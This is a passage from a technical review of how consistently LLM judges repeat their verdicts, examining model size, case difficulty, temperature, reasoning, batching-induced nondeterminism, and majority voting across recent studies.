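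Within one company's range, the bigger models seem more consistent. "Bigger" here means more expensive, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes parameter counts for these models. On both benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its verdicts more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did so more often than Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 was more consistent than GPT-5.4-mini by 4 points on MT-Bench and 6 or 7 on JudgeBench. But the pattern depends on the release. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Haiku 4.5 was far more consistent than Sonnet 4.5, the release before Sonnet 4.6.

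Newer models were not generally more reliable. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, scored 0.960 and 0.941, slightly higher than its successor, Sonnet 4.6, on both sets. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4.1 on MT-Bench but better on JudgeBench.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), a second study with identical reruns, also found that a small judge, Gemma2 9B, was more consistent than the larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Twelve judges evaluated every dataset five times at temperature 0 with each of three prompts. The lowest percentage agreement for any combination of judge and prompt was 95.54%, so the choice among these judges makes little practical difference to repeatability at temperature 0.

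### "Newer and larger" models

Haldar and Hockenmaier did report an advantage for size. They ran three open models three times each at temperature 0.6: Llama 3.1 70B, a Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. On SummaC, a set of 5,212 summaries to label as consistent or inconsistent with their source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for the DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen3. If both labels were equally common, those values would correspond to repeat agreement of about 66%, 81% and 89%. Alpha was lower for all three on 761 MT-Bench conversations: 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, in the same order.

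The paper's explanation is that agreement "gets better for newer and larger models". The order on both benchmarks matches the order of release, but it doesn't match the order of size. Llama 3.1 70B came last on both, although it has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B. It is also the only one of the three that isn't a reasoning model, so the gap might come from reasoning, from better training, or from something specific to Llama. Comparing three models from different lines can't show which.

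The ranking also changed with the criterion. On SummEval, the judges scored 1,700 summaries from 1 to 5 separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The DeepSeek model and Qwen3 were each stable across runs on coherence and consistency. Llama did best only on fluency, where all three judges had low alphas. Alpha may exaggerate the inconsistency on fluency if the judges gave nearly every summary the same score.

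Comparing these results with those of Norman and colleagues suggests that a model's consistency figure means little without its settings. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. Whenever three runs aren't unanimous, at least two of the three pairs disagree, so its exact repeat agreement was at most 74%. Qwen 3 8B, a quarter of the size, reached 99.2% on a larger selection from the same benchmark. The prompts differed, but the most likely causes are the temperature (0.6 against 0) and reasoning, which Norman and colleagues switched off for Qwen and Haldar and Hockenmaier apparently left on. The gap of at least 25 points is more than twice the range across all 17 judges in the table.

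### Sizes within one family

The most direct way to vary size is to stay within one model family, as Yang and colleagues did with Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They ran the main comparison at temperature 0.1 on four datasets, alongside four releases of MiniMax M2, and tested consistency by swapping the order of the two responses. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that includes superficially attractive wrong answers, the smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32% of its verdicts after the swap, while the MiniMax judges changed 12–15%.

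Across all eight judges, the rate of position flips had a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy against LLMBar's labels. This is weak evidence that parameter count itself reduces position flips. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because a judge that contradicts itself when the order changes must be wrong in one of the two orders. A judge with a flip rate of 32% therefore can't average more than 84% accuracy over both orders. The correlation also comes from a single dataset and only two model families, one of which was both more accurate and less prone to flips.

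The benefit of size to accuracy can run out quickly. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46% at 1.7 billion parameters to 62% at 4 billion, but only to 68% at 32 billion. Yang and colleagues tested each increase in size on the cases where both judges gave readable answers, and corrected for running 18 such tests. Only the increase from 1.7 to 4 billion remained statistically significant, and only on LLMBar and a sample from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots. On the other two datasets, the 32-billion judge scored slightly lower than the 1.7-billion one.

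The same paper contains indirect evidence about identical reruns. For an experiment on voting, Yang and colleagues sampled one judge repeatedly at temperature 0.7 and estimated how strongly the errors of the samples correlated. When a judge chooses between two responses, the chance that two runs disagree is

disagreement = 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ)

where a is the judge's accuracy and ρ is the error correlation. For the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972. With accuracies between 46% and 68%, this implies that only 1–3% of verdicts would differ between two runs. For the MiniMax judges, ρ was between 0.664 and 0.706. At an accuracy of 85%, that would mean about 8% of verdicts.

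The two kinds of test rank the families in opposite orders. The MiniMax judges had fewer position flips than the smallest Qwen3 judge, but the Qwen3 judges were more likely to repeat a verdict when nothing changed. The same reversal appears in the data from Norman and colleagues, where Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat agreement on MT-Bench and also the highest position flip rate, at 19%. Evidence that larger judges are more consistent when positions are swapped therefore doesn't show that they are more consistent across reruns.

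*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* provides the other comparison within a model family. It introduces SAGE, a test suite of 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers once in each order, at the model's default temperature. The instability score is the share of pairs judged differently in the two orders. Because each order runs only once, the score can't separate the effect of answer order from sampling noise.

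The paper tested the July 2025 versions of three Qwen3 models. Two of them are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

| Judge | Total parameters | Parameters active per token | Instability, easy set | Instability, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 0.126 | 0.388 |
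| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 0.162 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 0.098 | 0.331 |

The 4-billion-parameter model was somewhat more stable than the 30-billion one, so stability did not consistently increase with total parameters. It did increase with active parameters, which numbered 3, 4 and 22 billion in the three models. This could mean that active parameters matter more than total parameters, or it could be chance, since there were only three models. The difference between 3 and 4 billion active parameters is small, and those two models also differ in architecture.

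Sampling luck can't explain the gap, because the overall score moved by only about 0.002 for Qwen3-4B and 0.003 for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the researchers repeated the evaluation ten times. Individual verdicts may still have varied, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score. A larger concern is that another experiment in the paper gives Qwen3-30B-A3B a baseline of 0.649 on the hard set instead of 0.413, while Qwen3-4B's baseline barely differs. Qwen3-4B is ahead on both figures, but a discrepancy that large suggests that something in the setup changed, and it makes the size of the gap unreliable.

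The larger model was also less stable in an older pair from the same paper. On the hard set, Qwen2.5-3B had an instability of 0.687 and Qwen2.5-7B had 0.815. A judge that picked at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would score 0.667. Noise alone can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B did worse than random, so it must often have chosen the same position in both orders. A judge like that could look very consistent on an identical rerun.

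*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) has the design that comes closest to separating these effects. Each of 25 judges sees an item four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instructions. The repeats under identical wording give a test-retest figure for each of four tasks, and the researchers do not interpret a judge's result on any task where that figure is below 0.90. Sixteen of the 25 judges reached 0.90 on all four tasks. Within a single model family, parameter count did not predict how consistent verdicts stayed when the wording changed.

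### Harder cases change more verdicts

Case difficulty affects consistency more regularly than judge size does. In the data from Norman and colleagues, 14 of the 17 judges were less consistent on the harder JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. GLM-5 fell furthest, from 0.934 to 0.840, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B each fell by 0.06 to 0.08. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 stayed level, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose by less than the margin of error.

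The margin, or how strongly a judge favours one response over the other, explains most of this. JudgeBench problems have right answers, so a judge that can solve one should have a wide margin, while a judge that can't is choosing between two plausible solutions. Consistent with this explanation, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B was just as steady but far less accurate, so a wide margin can also come from something unrelated to the problem.

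JudgeBench differs from MT-Bench in subject and labels as well as difficulty. SAGE allows a closer comparison because its easy and hard sets use the same 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they are much closer in quality. All thirteen judges were less stable on the hard set. Instability rose from 0.072 to 0.250 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest judge, and from 0.221 to 0.573 for Llama 3.1 8B.

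The effect does not seem to depend on which model wrote the answers. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers with ones from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a judge's instability on the hard set went from 0.388 to 0.386. Human annotators were also less consistent on harder items, with instability of 0.145 on a sample of the easy set and 0.332 on the hard one. The human figures aren't a fair baseline for a single judge, because different people saw the two orders and some of the instability is disagreement between them.

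Identical reruns on code show the effect most clearly. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested three judges on 5,352 pairs of programs, program repairs or unit tests, with one correct and one incorrect item in each pair. The prompt told the judge to write its own answer first and then choose between the two, with no ties. Each judge saw every pair twice with the same settings (a temperature of 0.6 for the models the researchers hosted themselves). The benchmark labels each pair's difficulty by how many strong language model judges get it right.

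| Task | Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Qwen3-4B | 91.7% | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| | GPT (version not given) | 93.1% | 78.9% | 78.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 59.6% | 56.3% | 59.3% |
| Code repair | Qwen3-4B | 97.0% | 91.9% | 83.1% |
| | GPT | 97.8% | 93.2% | 85.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 68.7% | 64.9% | 64.1% |
| Test generation | Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 63.8% | 58.6% |
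| | GPT | 87.8% | 66.1% | 62.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7% | 47.2% | 49.7% |

These figures measure exact agreement between repeated runs, and choosing at random between the two possible verdicts would score 50%. For Qwen3-4B and GPT, agreement fell at every step from easy to hard, and on hard test-generation cases about four verdicts in ten changed between runs. The task mattered as much as the difficulty label, with verdicts on hard repairs about as repeatable as those on easy unit tests.

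Agreement between Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's repeated verdicts barely changed with difficulty, because it was already low on easy cases. On test generation, the model's second verdict was effectively unrelated to its first. A judge that can't tell the responses apart even on easy cases has narrow margins throughout, and harder cases can't narrow them much further.

The agreement figures for Qwen3-4B overstate its consistency. It returned a usable verdict in only 44% of cases, often because it kept writing until it ran out of space, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder-3B answered about 99% of the time. The missing cases seem to have been disproportionately hard. On test generation, GPT had higher agreement at every difficulty level, but Qwen3-4B had higher agreement overall, 70.6% against 69.9%. That can happen only if hard cases make up a smaller share of Qwen3-4B's total than of GPT's. If the three difficulty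 levels were weighted by their actual number of cases, Qwen3-4B's overall agreement would be about 66%. If a missing verdict counted as a failure to repeat, its agreement would be below 50% on each of the three tasks.

Average agreement therefore depends partly on the test set. The same judge, GPT, could have a repeat agreement of 98% on easy repairs and 62% on hard unit tests. The difference between a large judge's figure in one paper and a small judge's figure in another mostly reflects the test cases.

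### What changes along with size

A difference in consistency between two judges may have little to do with parameter count. Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the two small Qwen judges of code, are almost the same size, yet their overall repeat agreement differs by 20 to 26 points, though missing verdicts may account for some of that. The models come from different generations, only Qwen2.5-Coder-3B specializes in code, and Qwen3-4B writes much more before it decides. Any of these differences could matter more than the extra billion parameters.

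Changing the prompt can have an equally large effect on the same model. Zhao and colleagues added a note to the prompt that described the first response as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant. On code generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's repeat agreement rose from 59% to 86%, mainly because it now chose the first response nearly every time. No size comparison in these studies showed a gain that large.

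How a judge is accessed also affects its consistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a judge's repeated verdicts agreed much less when it ran inside an agent harness (software that wraps a model in extra instructions and tools) than when it was called directly. Norman and colleagues reached seven open models through one hosting company, Fireworks, and the closed ones through their developers. The seven ranged from 0.888 to 0.992 on MT-Bench, so the choice of host can't explain the whole spread. But a host may run different models on different hardware or under different loads, and at temperature 0 such details are the main source of variation.

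In most of these comparisons, the models differ in release date, training method, reasoning and serving as well as size, so the difference in consistency can't be attributed to any one of these factors. The Qwen3 family allows a cleaner comparison, but it has only a few sizes, and the two studies that used it to compare sizes tested order swaps rather than identical reruns. Larger models don't always give more repeatable verdicts, since Qwen 3 8B, Gemma2 9B and Qwen3-32B were all more consistent than larger models on identical reruns. The evidence doesn't show whether size would help if everything else stayed fixed.

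The most recent judges in these comparisons are GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and MiniMax M2.7, all from March 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch report 87% for a later model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but they used 82 pairs at temperature 1, so their result can't show whether newer judges repeat their verdicts more or less often than the ones in the table.

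## Experiments on temperature, reasoning and serving

Comparing judges from different companies can't show why verdicts change, because the judges differ in too many ways. Other experiments keep the model fixed and change its temperature, its reasoning or the software that runs it. Temperature has the clearest effect, although setting it to 0 doesn't make a judge on a shared service deterministic.

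### From temperature 1 to temperature 0

Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair. The questions covered ten categories, including coding, writing, maths and ethics. GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer in each pair and GPT-4o the other, and Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. When the judges scored the answers separately, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The flip rates therefore apply to closely matched answers, and the same judges would probably flip less often on pairs with an obvious winner.

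The 50 runs used a temperature of 1, the default in OpenAI's service. Yagubyan then repeated each comparison ten times at temperature 0.

| Flip rate | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| At temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| At temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Relative fall | 79% | 43% |

The result for GPT-4.1-mini is less certain. With only 29 questions, the 95% interval for its flip rate at temperature 1 runs from 7.7% to 20.3%, which just includes the 7.9% measured at temperature 0. The test at temperature 0 also used fewer runs, which slightly lowers the measured flip rate on evenly split questions. A judge equally likely to give either of two answers has an expected flip rate of 44% over 50 runs but 38% over ten.

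The main experiment reportedly randomised response order, which is a bigger complication. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% without any randomness of its own. The paper also defines its verdict "A" as both the answer shown first and GPT-4o-mini's answer. Both definitions can be true only if GPT-4o-mini's answer always came first, which contradicts the reported random order.

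The results for single questions fit the second meaning better. GPT-4o-mini chose A in all 50 trials on several questions and B in all 50 on another, which would be odd if the letters stood for positions. One of the paper's main findings is that A won the majority on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge, which Yagubyan reads as a bias towards the first position. If the letters stand for particular answers, this finding needs a different explanation, possibly a preference for answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The paper also mentions this possibility in its limitations.

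Order probably affects the flip rates at temperature 0 too. The paper says only that this part repeats the pairwise comparison, which implies that the order was again random. In that design, a deterministic judge still flips on any question where its verdict depends on the order, with an expected flip rate of 38% over ten runs. GPT-4.1-mini flipped on seven questions, and its overall rate of 7.9% means that those seven averaged about 33%, so order alone could explain all the flips that remained at temperature 0. Yagubyan attributes them to numerical effects in OpenAI's service. That may be partly right, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

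Some inconsistency remains at temperature 0 even when the answers are always shown in the same order. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two smaller Gemini models' answers to 50 Arena-Hard prompts, with about 128 tokens for reasoning. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten, about a third of the pairs of runs contradicted each other, or 6.4% across all 50 prompts. The same smaller model won overall in every run. Norman and colleagues also kept the order fixed, and GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on MT-Bench differed in about 4% of pairs of runs.

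Judges that score one answer at a time avoid the problem of order. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had such a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures, and their correlation with the levels the researchers had assigned was 0.88. This is an easy test of ranking, because averaging five scores removes much of the noise and the levels were far apart (−3, 0 and +3).

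Yagubyan also collected single-answer scores, but only at temperature 1. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points out of 10, while the two answers to a question differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on average. One score per answer is therefore too noisy to show which of two such answers the judge prefers.

A fairly high temperature can still leave most scores unchanged. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, used GPT-oss 120B as a judge at temperature 0.7. The judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models, and it scored every answer five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score in all five runs. The models' average scores moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, because changes to individual scores mostly cancelled out.

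### A temperature sweep with almost no effect

An experiment in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* seems to contradict these results. It tested the July 2025 versions of two Qwen3 judges at five temperatures and found that their instability scores, which come from swapping the two answers, barely changed.

| Judge and test set | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
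| Qwen3-4B, easy | 0.123 | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard | 0.379 | 0.378 | 0.379 | 0.378 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, easy | 0.160 | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.162 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard | 0.405 | 0.414 | 0.409 | 0.412 | 0.415 |

The paper takes the flat rows as evidence that the score reflects how the judge reasons and contains little sampling noise. That is reasonable for this score, but calculating it doesn't involve comparing identical runs, so it can't show that temperature has no effect on test-retest consistency.

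A formula from research on medical AI shows how the two measures are related. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out how often an AI agent's yes/no decision should change when someone alters the description of the patient. The same algebra applies to a judge when two answers swap places. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge prefers a particular answer when it comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second. Without ties,

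disagreement after a swap = average disagreement on an identical re-run + (p₁ − p₂)²

The first term is noise and the second is the effect of position. A lower temperature reduces the noise but can increase the effect of position, because a judge that slightly favours one position then chooses it more consistently. Here are two pairs of answers for which a one-token judge gives its more likely verdict 70% of the time at temperature 1.

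| What the judge favours | Re-run disagreement, T = 1 | Swap disagreement, T = 1 | Re-run disagreement, T = 0 | Swap disagreement, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer in both orders | 42% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Whichever answer comes first | 42% | 58% | 0% | 100% |

If a test set is split evenly between the two kinds, the instability score is 0.50 at both temperatures, even though disagreement between identical re-runs falls from 42% to zero.

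The Qwen3 judges may also have had little noise for a lower temperature to remove. The same paper reports a separate check in which a judge compared 800 pairs 20 times each, and at least 97% of the verdicts matched the judge's usual one for that pair. At that rate, two runs would disagree at most about 6% of the time. The paper doesn't name the judge or its temperature. But if the Qwen3 judges were similar, noise would account for only a small part of their instability of about 0.4 on the hard set, and position for most of the rest, so changing the temperature could hardly affect the score. Yagubyan's judges, by contrast, gave noisy verdicts on many close calls, and the flip rate measured that noise directly.

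### Reasoning before the verdict

Early work on temperature and reasoning measured how well a model's ratings agreed with those of experts, rather than how consistent its repeated verdicts were. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate news summaries with and without chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before the score. They averaged ten ratings per summary and correlated the averages with expert ratings. The correlation fell steadily as the temperature rose when the model gave no reasoning, but with reasoning it rose sharply up to a temperature of about 0.5, then levelled off or fell.

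The likely explanation is that a higher temperature produces more varied arguments, whose errors partly cancel when the ratings are averaged. At temperature 0 the ten ratings are nearly identical, so averaging them gains little. The result supports a higher temperature for averaging many ratings made with reasoning, but not for a single run. The paper recommended a single rating at temperature 0 without reasoning.

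Stureborg and colleagues measured repeatability in a separate experiment with GPT-4. Krippendorff's alpha between its repeated ratings was 0.587, lower than the 0.659 between different human experts. Norman and colleagues cite both this paper and Haldar and Hockenmaier's for the broader claim that judges repeat over 95% of verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. The cited experiments are weak evidence for the 70% figure, because Haldar and Hockenmaier ran their three judges at temperature 0.6, and Stureborg and colleagues' temperature experiment with GPT-3.5 measured correlation with experts rather than repeatability.

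Newer models let users switch reasoning on and off. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the two modes in small Qwen3 judges. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they swapped the order of the answers in a sample from RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferred answers.

| Type of question | Same verdict after a swap, reasoning off | Same verdict after a swap, reasoning on |
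|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Hard chat | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Maths and code | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Average | 83.4% | 91.3% |

The gain is largest where working through the problem can reveal a right answer. On maths and code, accuracy against RewardBench's labels rose from 77% to 96%, and a judge that is right in both orders gives the same verdict in both. Reasoning made no difference on ordinary chat, where the judge was already consistent. The temperature was slightly lower with reasoning (0.6 rather than 0.7), but that is unlikely to explain a gain of 20 points.

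*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested a milder change, in which thirteen judges gave a verdict with or without writing an explanation first. These are the instability scores for six of them.

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
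| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.133 | 0.191 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |

On the easy set, ten of the thirteen judges were less stable without an explanation. On the hard set, seven were less stable and six were more stable, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini clearly more stable when they gave only a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason internally before answering, so removing the explanation may not have removed much of its reasoning. Qwen3-30B-A3B has two conflicting baselines on the hard set. The higher one, from an experiment on debates between judges, exactly matches the verdict-only result in the table, so that experiment almost certainly used verdicts without explanations.

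In the same paper, GPT-oss 120B's verdicts became modestly more stable as reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high. Effort may be the only one of these settings that users can change on some newer judges. Rao and Callison-Burch could vary the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, but not its temperature.

Models also differ in how much they reason when reasoning is switched on. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models in instant and thinking modes. In thinking mode, Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Agreement between the models on moral verdicts hardly changed (an alpha of 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other). In three of the five models, reasoning made verdicts depend less on the demographics of the people involved, and it didn't increase that dependence in the other two. A model that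 uses 33 tokens may barely be reasoning, so an average over all five probably understates the effect of longer reasoning.

All these results concern changes to the input or agreement between models. Yorke's test of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 used identical re-runs instead, and outcomes changed more often when the prompt asked for reasoning first. This is compatible with the other results, because reasoning can make a judge less sensitive to position by helping it work out which answer is better, while each extra sentence also gives two runs another chance to diverge.

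### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature 0, where the output should in principle always be the same. This happens because the result of the arithmetic can depend on what else the server is processing.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice, for a total of 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

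A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which it computes from long sums. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. Kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor, split up these sums differently depending on the size and shape of the batch, so the same request can get slightly different logits when it runs alone and when it shares a batch. Users of a shared service can't control this, because the batch depends on who else is using the service at that moment.

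These differences usually don't change the output. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Each later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the reply can be completely different. When the model is a judge, one different token early in its explanation can lead to a different argument and a different verdict.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often the first of these changes happens. They ran five open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on maths and coding problems, and compared the output from batches of various sizes with a deterministic reference. Up to the point where the texts diverged, the batch changed the chosen token at 0.3–1.3% of steps.

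Most of the changes happened at near-ties. A competitor was usually within 0.25 logits of the leading token (odds of about 1.3 to 1 between the two) at steps where the token changed, but rarely at steps where it stayed the same. This is the margin model applied to single tokens. The models' internal state also stayed close to the reference until the first changed token and then jumped.

Even these low rates can matter in a long reply. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, a 200-token explanation would have a 63% chance of containing at least one change, compared with 0.5% for a one-token verdict. The verdict that follows the explanation is much less likely to change, because most changes of wording don't affect the conclusion. But such changes may partly explain why GPT-4.1's outcomes changed more often in Yorke's test when it reasoned first.

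A server doesn't have to recheck every token, because it can recognise the steps where the token might change between runs. The MarginGate method repeats the calculation deterministically only when the top two tokens are nearly tied, and corrects the token if the results differ. Chu and colleagues got completely repeatable text by rechecking 19% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Qwen2.5 14B. A small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had more near-ties and needed checks at about half of its steps.

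Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) studied rounding directly in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. In float16, a 16-bit number format, 62 of 32,640 token choices changed between the two. In all 62 cases, the two leading tokens were less than 0.05 logits apart. Nothing changed when they ran the text alone a second time, so the differences came from the batch and would repeat exactly with the same batch shape.

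In a second comparison, batching changed fewer choices at higher precision: 320 in bfloat16, 45 in float16 (a finer 16-bit format) and none in the 32-bit format. The effect also depended on text length and batch size. In bfloat16, texts of 512 tokens gave identical results at every batch size tested, while texts of 384 tokens did so in batches of 32 but not in batches of 8 or 16. A developer who checks repeatability at only one text length could therefore miss the problem.

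Batches are more predictable on a private server, and the results for medical agents in *Instability Floors* fit this. At temperature 0, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own hardware gave the same decisions in all five runs, while the decisions of a model on a commercial service still varied between runs.

### How often serving changes a result

A changed word matters to most users only if it changes the final result. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured how often that happens, using Qwen3 4B at temperature 0 on one graphics card. The model answered 3,380 questions from five benchmarks of maths, general knowledge and programming. Rane restarted the server and ran everything again, then sent the same questions in a different order. He repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch.

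| What changed between runs | Texts that differed | Final answers that differed | Right/wrong results that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server restarted, default kernels | 24.56% | 3.01% | 1.38% |
| Questions reordered, default kernels | 29.00% | 3.57% | 1.72% |
| Either, batch-invariant kernels | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The differences disappeared completely once batching could no longer affect the arithmetic, which is strong evidence that batching caused them. In one example under the default kernels, the model correctly answered 26 to a word problem. With a supposedly harmless speed feature switched on, the text was identical for the first 46% of its length, but then it included one extra word and ended with the wrong answer, 13.

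All the changes behind the 1.38% arose in the model that answered the questions, so the figure is not a flip rate for judges. Ordinary programs graded that model by checking its answers and running its code, and when Rane regraded the saved outputs of three runs, none of the 10,140 grades changed. A language model judge produces text by the same process as the answering model, so batch-invariant kernels should make its verdicts repeatable too. How much a judge would vary under default kernels probably depends on how close its cases are and how much it writes. In Rane's experiment, reordering the questions changed about 6% of results on hard maths problems with long solutions, but less than 0.5% on general-knowledge questions.

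Batch-invariant kernels made generation only about 4% slower in this setup. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say that such kernels usually halve speed, so the slowdown seems to depend heavily on the software and hardware. Someone who runs an open model as a judge can choose to use these kernels, but a customer of a commercial service usually has to accept whichever kernels the provider uses.

Even batch-invariant kernels guarantee the same result only if the model runs in the same way. When Rane compressed the model's stored intermediate values to 8 bits to save memory, 3.9% of right/wrong results changed even with these kernels. Overall accuracy moved by only half a point because gains and losses nearly cancelled. Differences like this could help explain why 22% of gpt-oss-120b's fact-checking verdicts changed when the same prompts went through another hosting service, although the cause is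 unknown.

A single re-run also gives a poor estimate of how many results change between runs. Rane restarted the unchanged server three times, and the number of results that differed between two of the runs ranged from 25 to 62 out of 3,380 (0.7% to 1.8%), depending on which two were compared.

### How many runs a stable verdict takes

Users who can't remove the variation can run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. To estimate how many runs this takes, Yagubyan drew random samples from the 50 runs per question at temperature 1 and checked how often a sample's majority verdict matched the majority of all 50.

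| Questions | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with a flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with a flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

A single run matched the 50-run verdict 86.6% of the time, and 20 runs matched it about 97% of the time. The average requirement of 11 runs fits few individual questions. If every question had an 86/14 split, three runs would match almost 95% of the time, and five would match 98% of the time. The requirement rises to 11 because a minority of questions are close to evenly split. With a 55/45 split, identifying the favoured verdict with 95% probability would take about 270 runs. In such cases, recording a tie or asking a person makes more sense than continuing to vote.

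Yagubyan recommends at least ten runs at temperature 0 with the answers in random order. However, that number comes from the runs at temperature 1, and part of the variation may be due to order. For a judge at temperature 0, running each order once would reveal most order effects with a fifth as many runs. Further runs in the same order would show only the remaining numerical variation.

Voting may also remove less noise than users expect. In *Instability Floors*, a majority vote over five runs reduced disagreement between repeated decisions by 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). It helped when one verdict was clearly more common than the other, but did little when the split was near 50/50. In Yagubyan's test, too, a majority counts as "correct" if it matches the verdict the judge gives most often, so the run counts in the table don't measure how many runs it would take to get the right answer.

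## Experiments that make the rubric more detailed

Researchers have tested fuller definitions, score descriptions, worked examples, fewer score levels, and yes/no items, but they usually measured whether these changes made the judge agree more with people. Only two of the studies below varied the rubric's detail and also ran the judge repeatedly on the same cases. In both studies, test-retest consistency changed little in most conditions.

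### Criteria and score descriptions

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) reports the more direct of these two tests. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers sampled five scores for each answer. The full prompt contained a reference answer and criteria, which included a general standard and a description of each score. The researchers then removed the criteria, the reference answer or both. They used two benchmarks, BIGGEN-Bench and EvalBiasBench, the second of which mixes correct answers with biased ones. People wrote the criteria for BIGGEN-Bench, and GPT-4o wrote them for EvalBiasBench. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha across the five scores.

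| Prompt includes | GPT-4o, BIGGEN-Bench | Llama, BIGGEN-Bench | GPT-4o, EvalBiasBench | Llama, EvalBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
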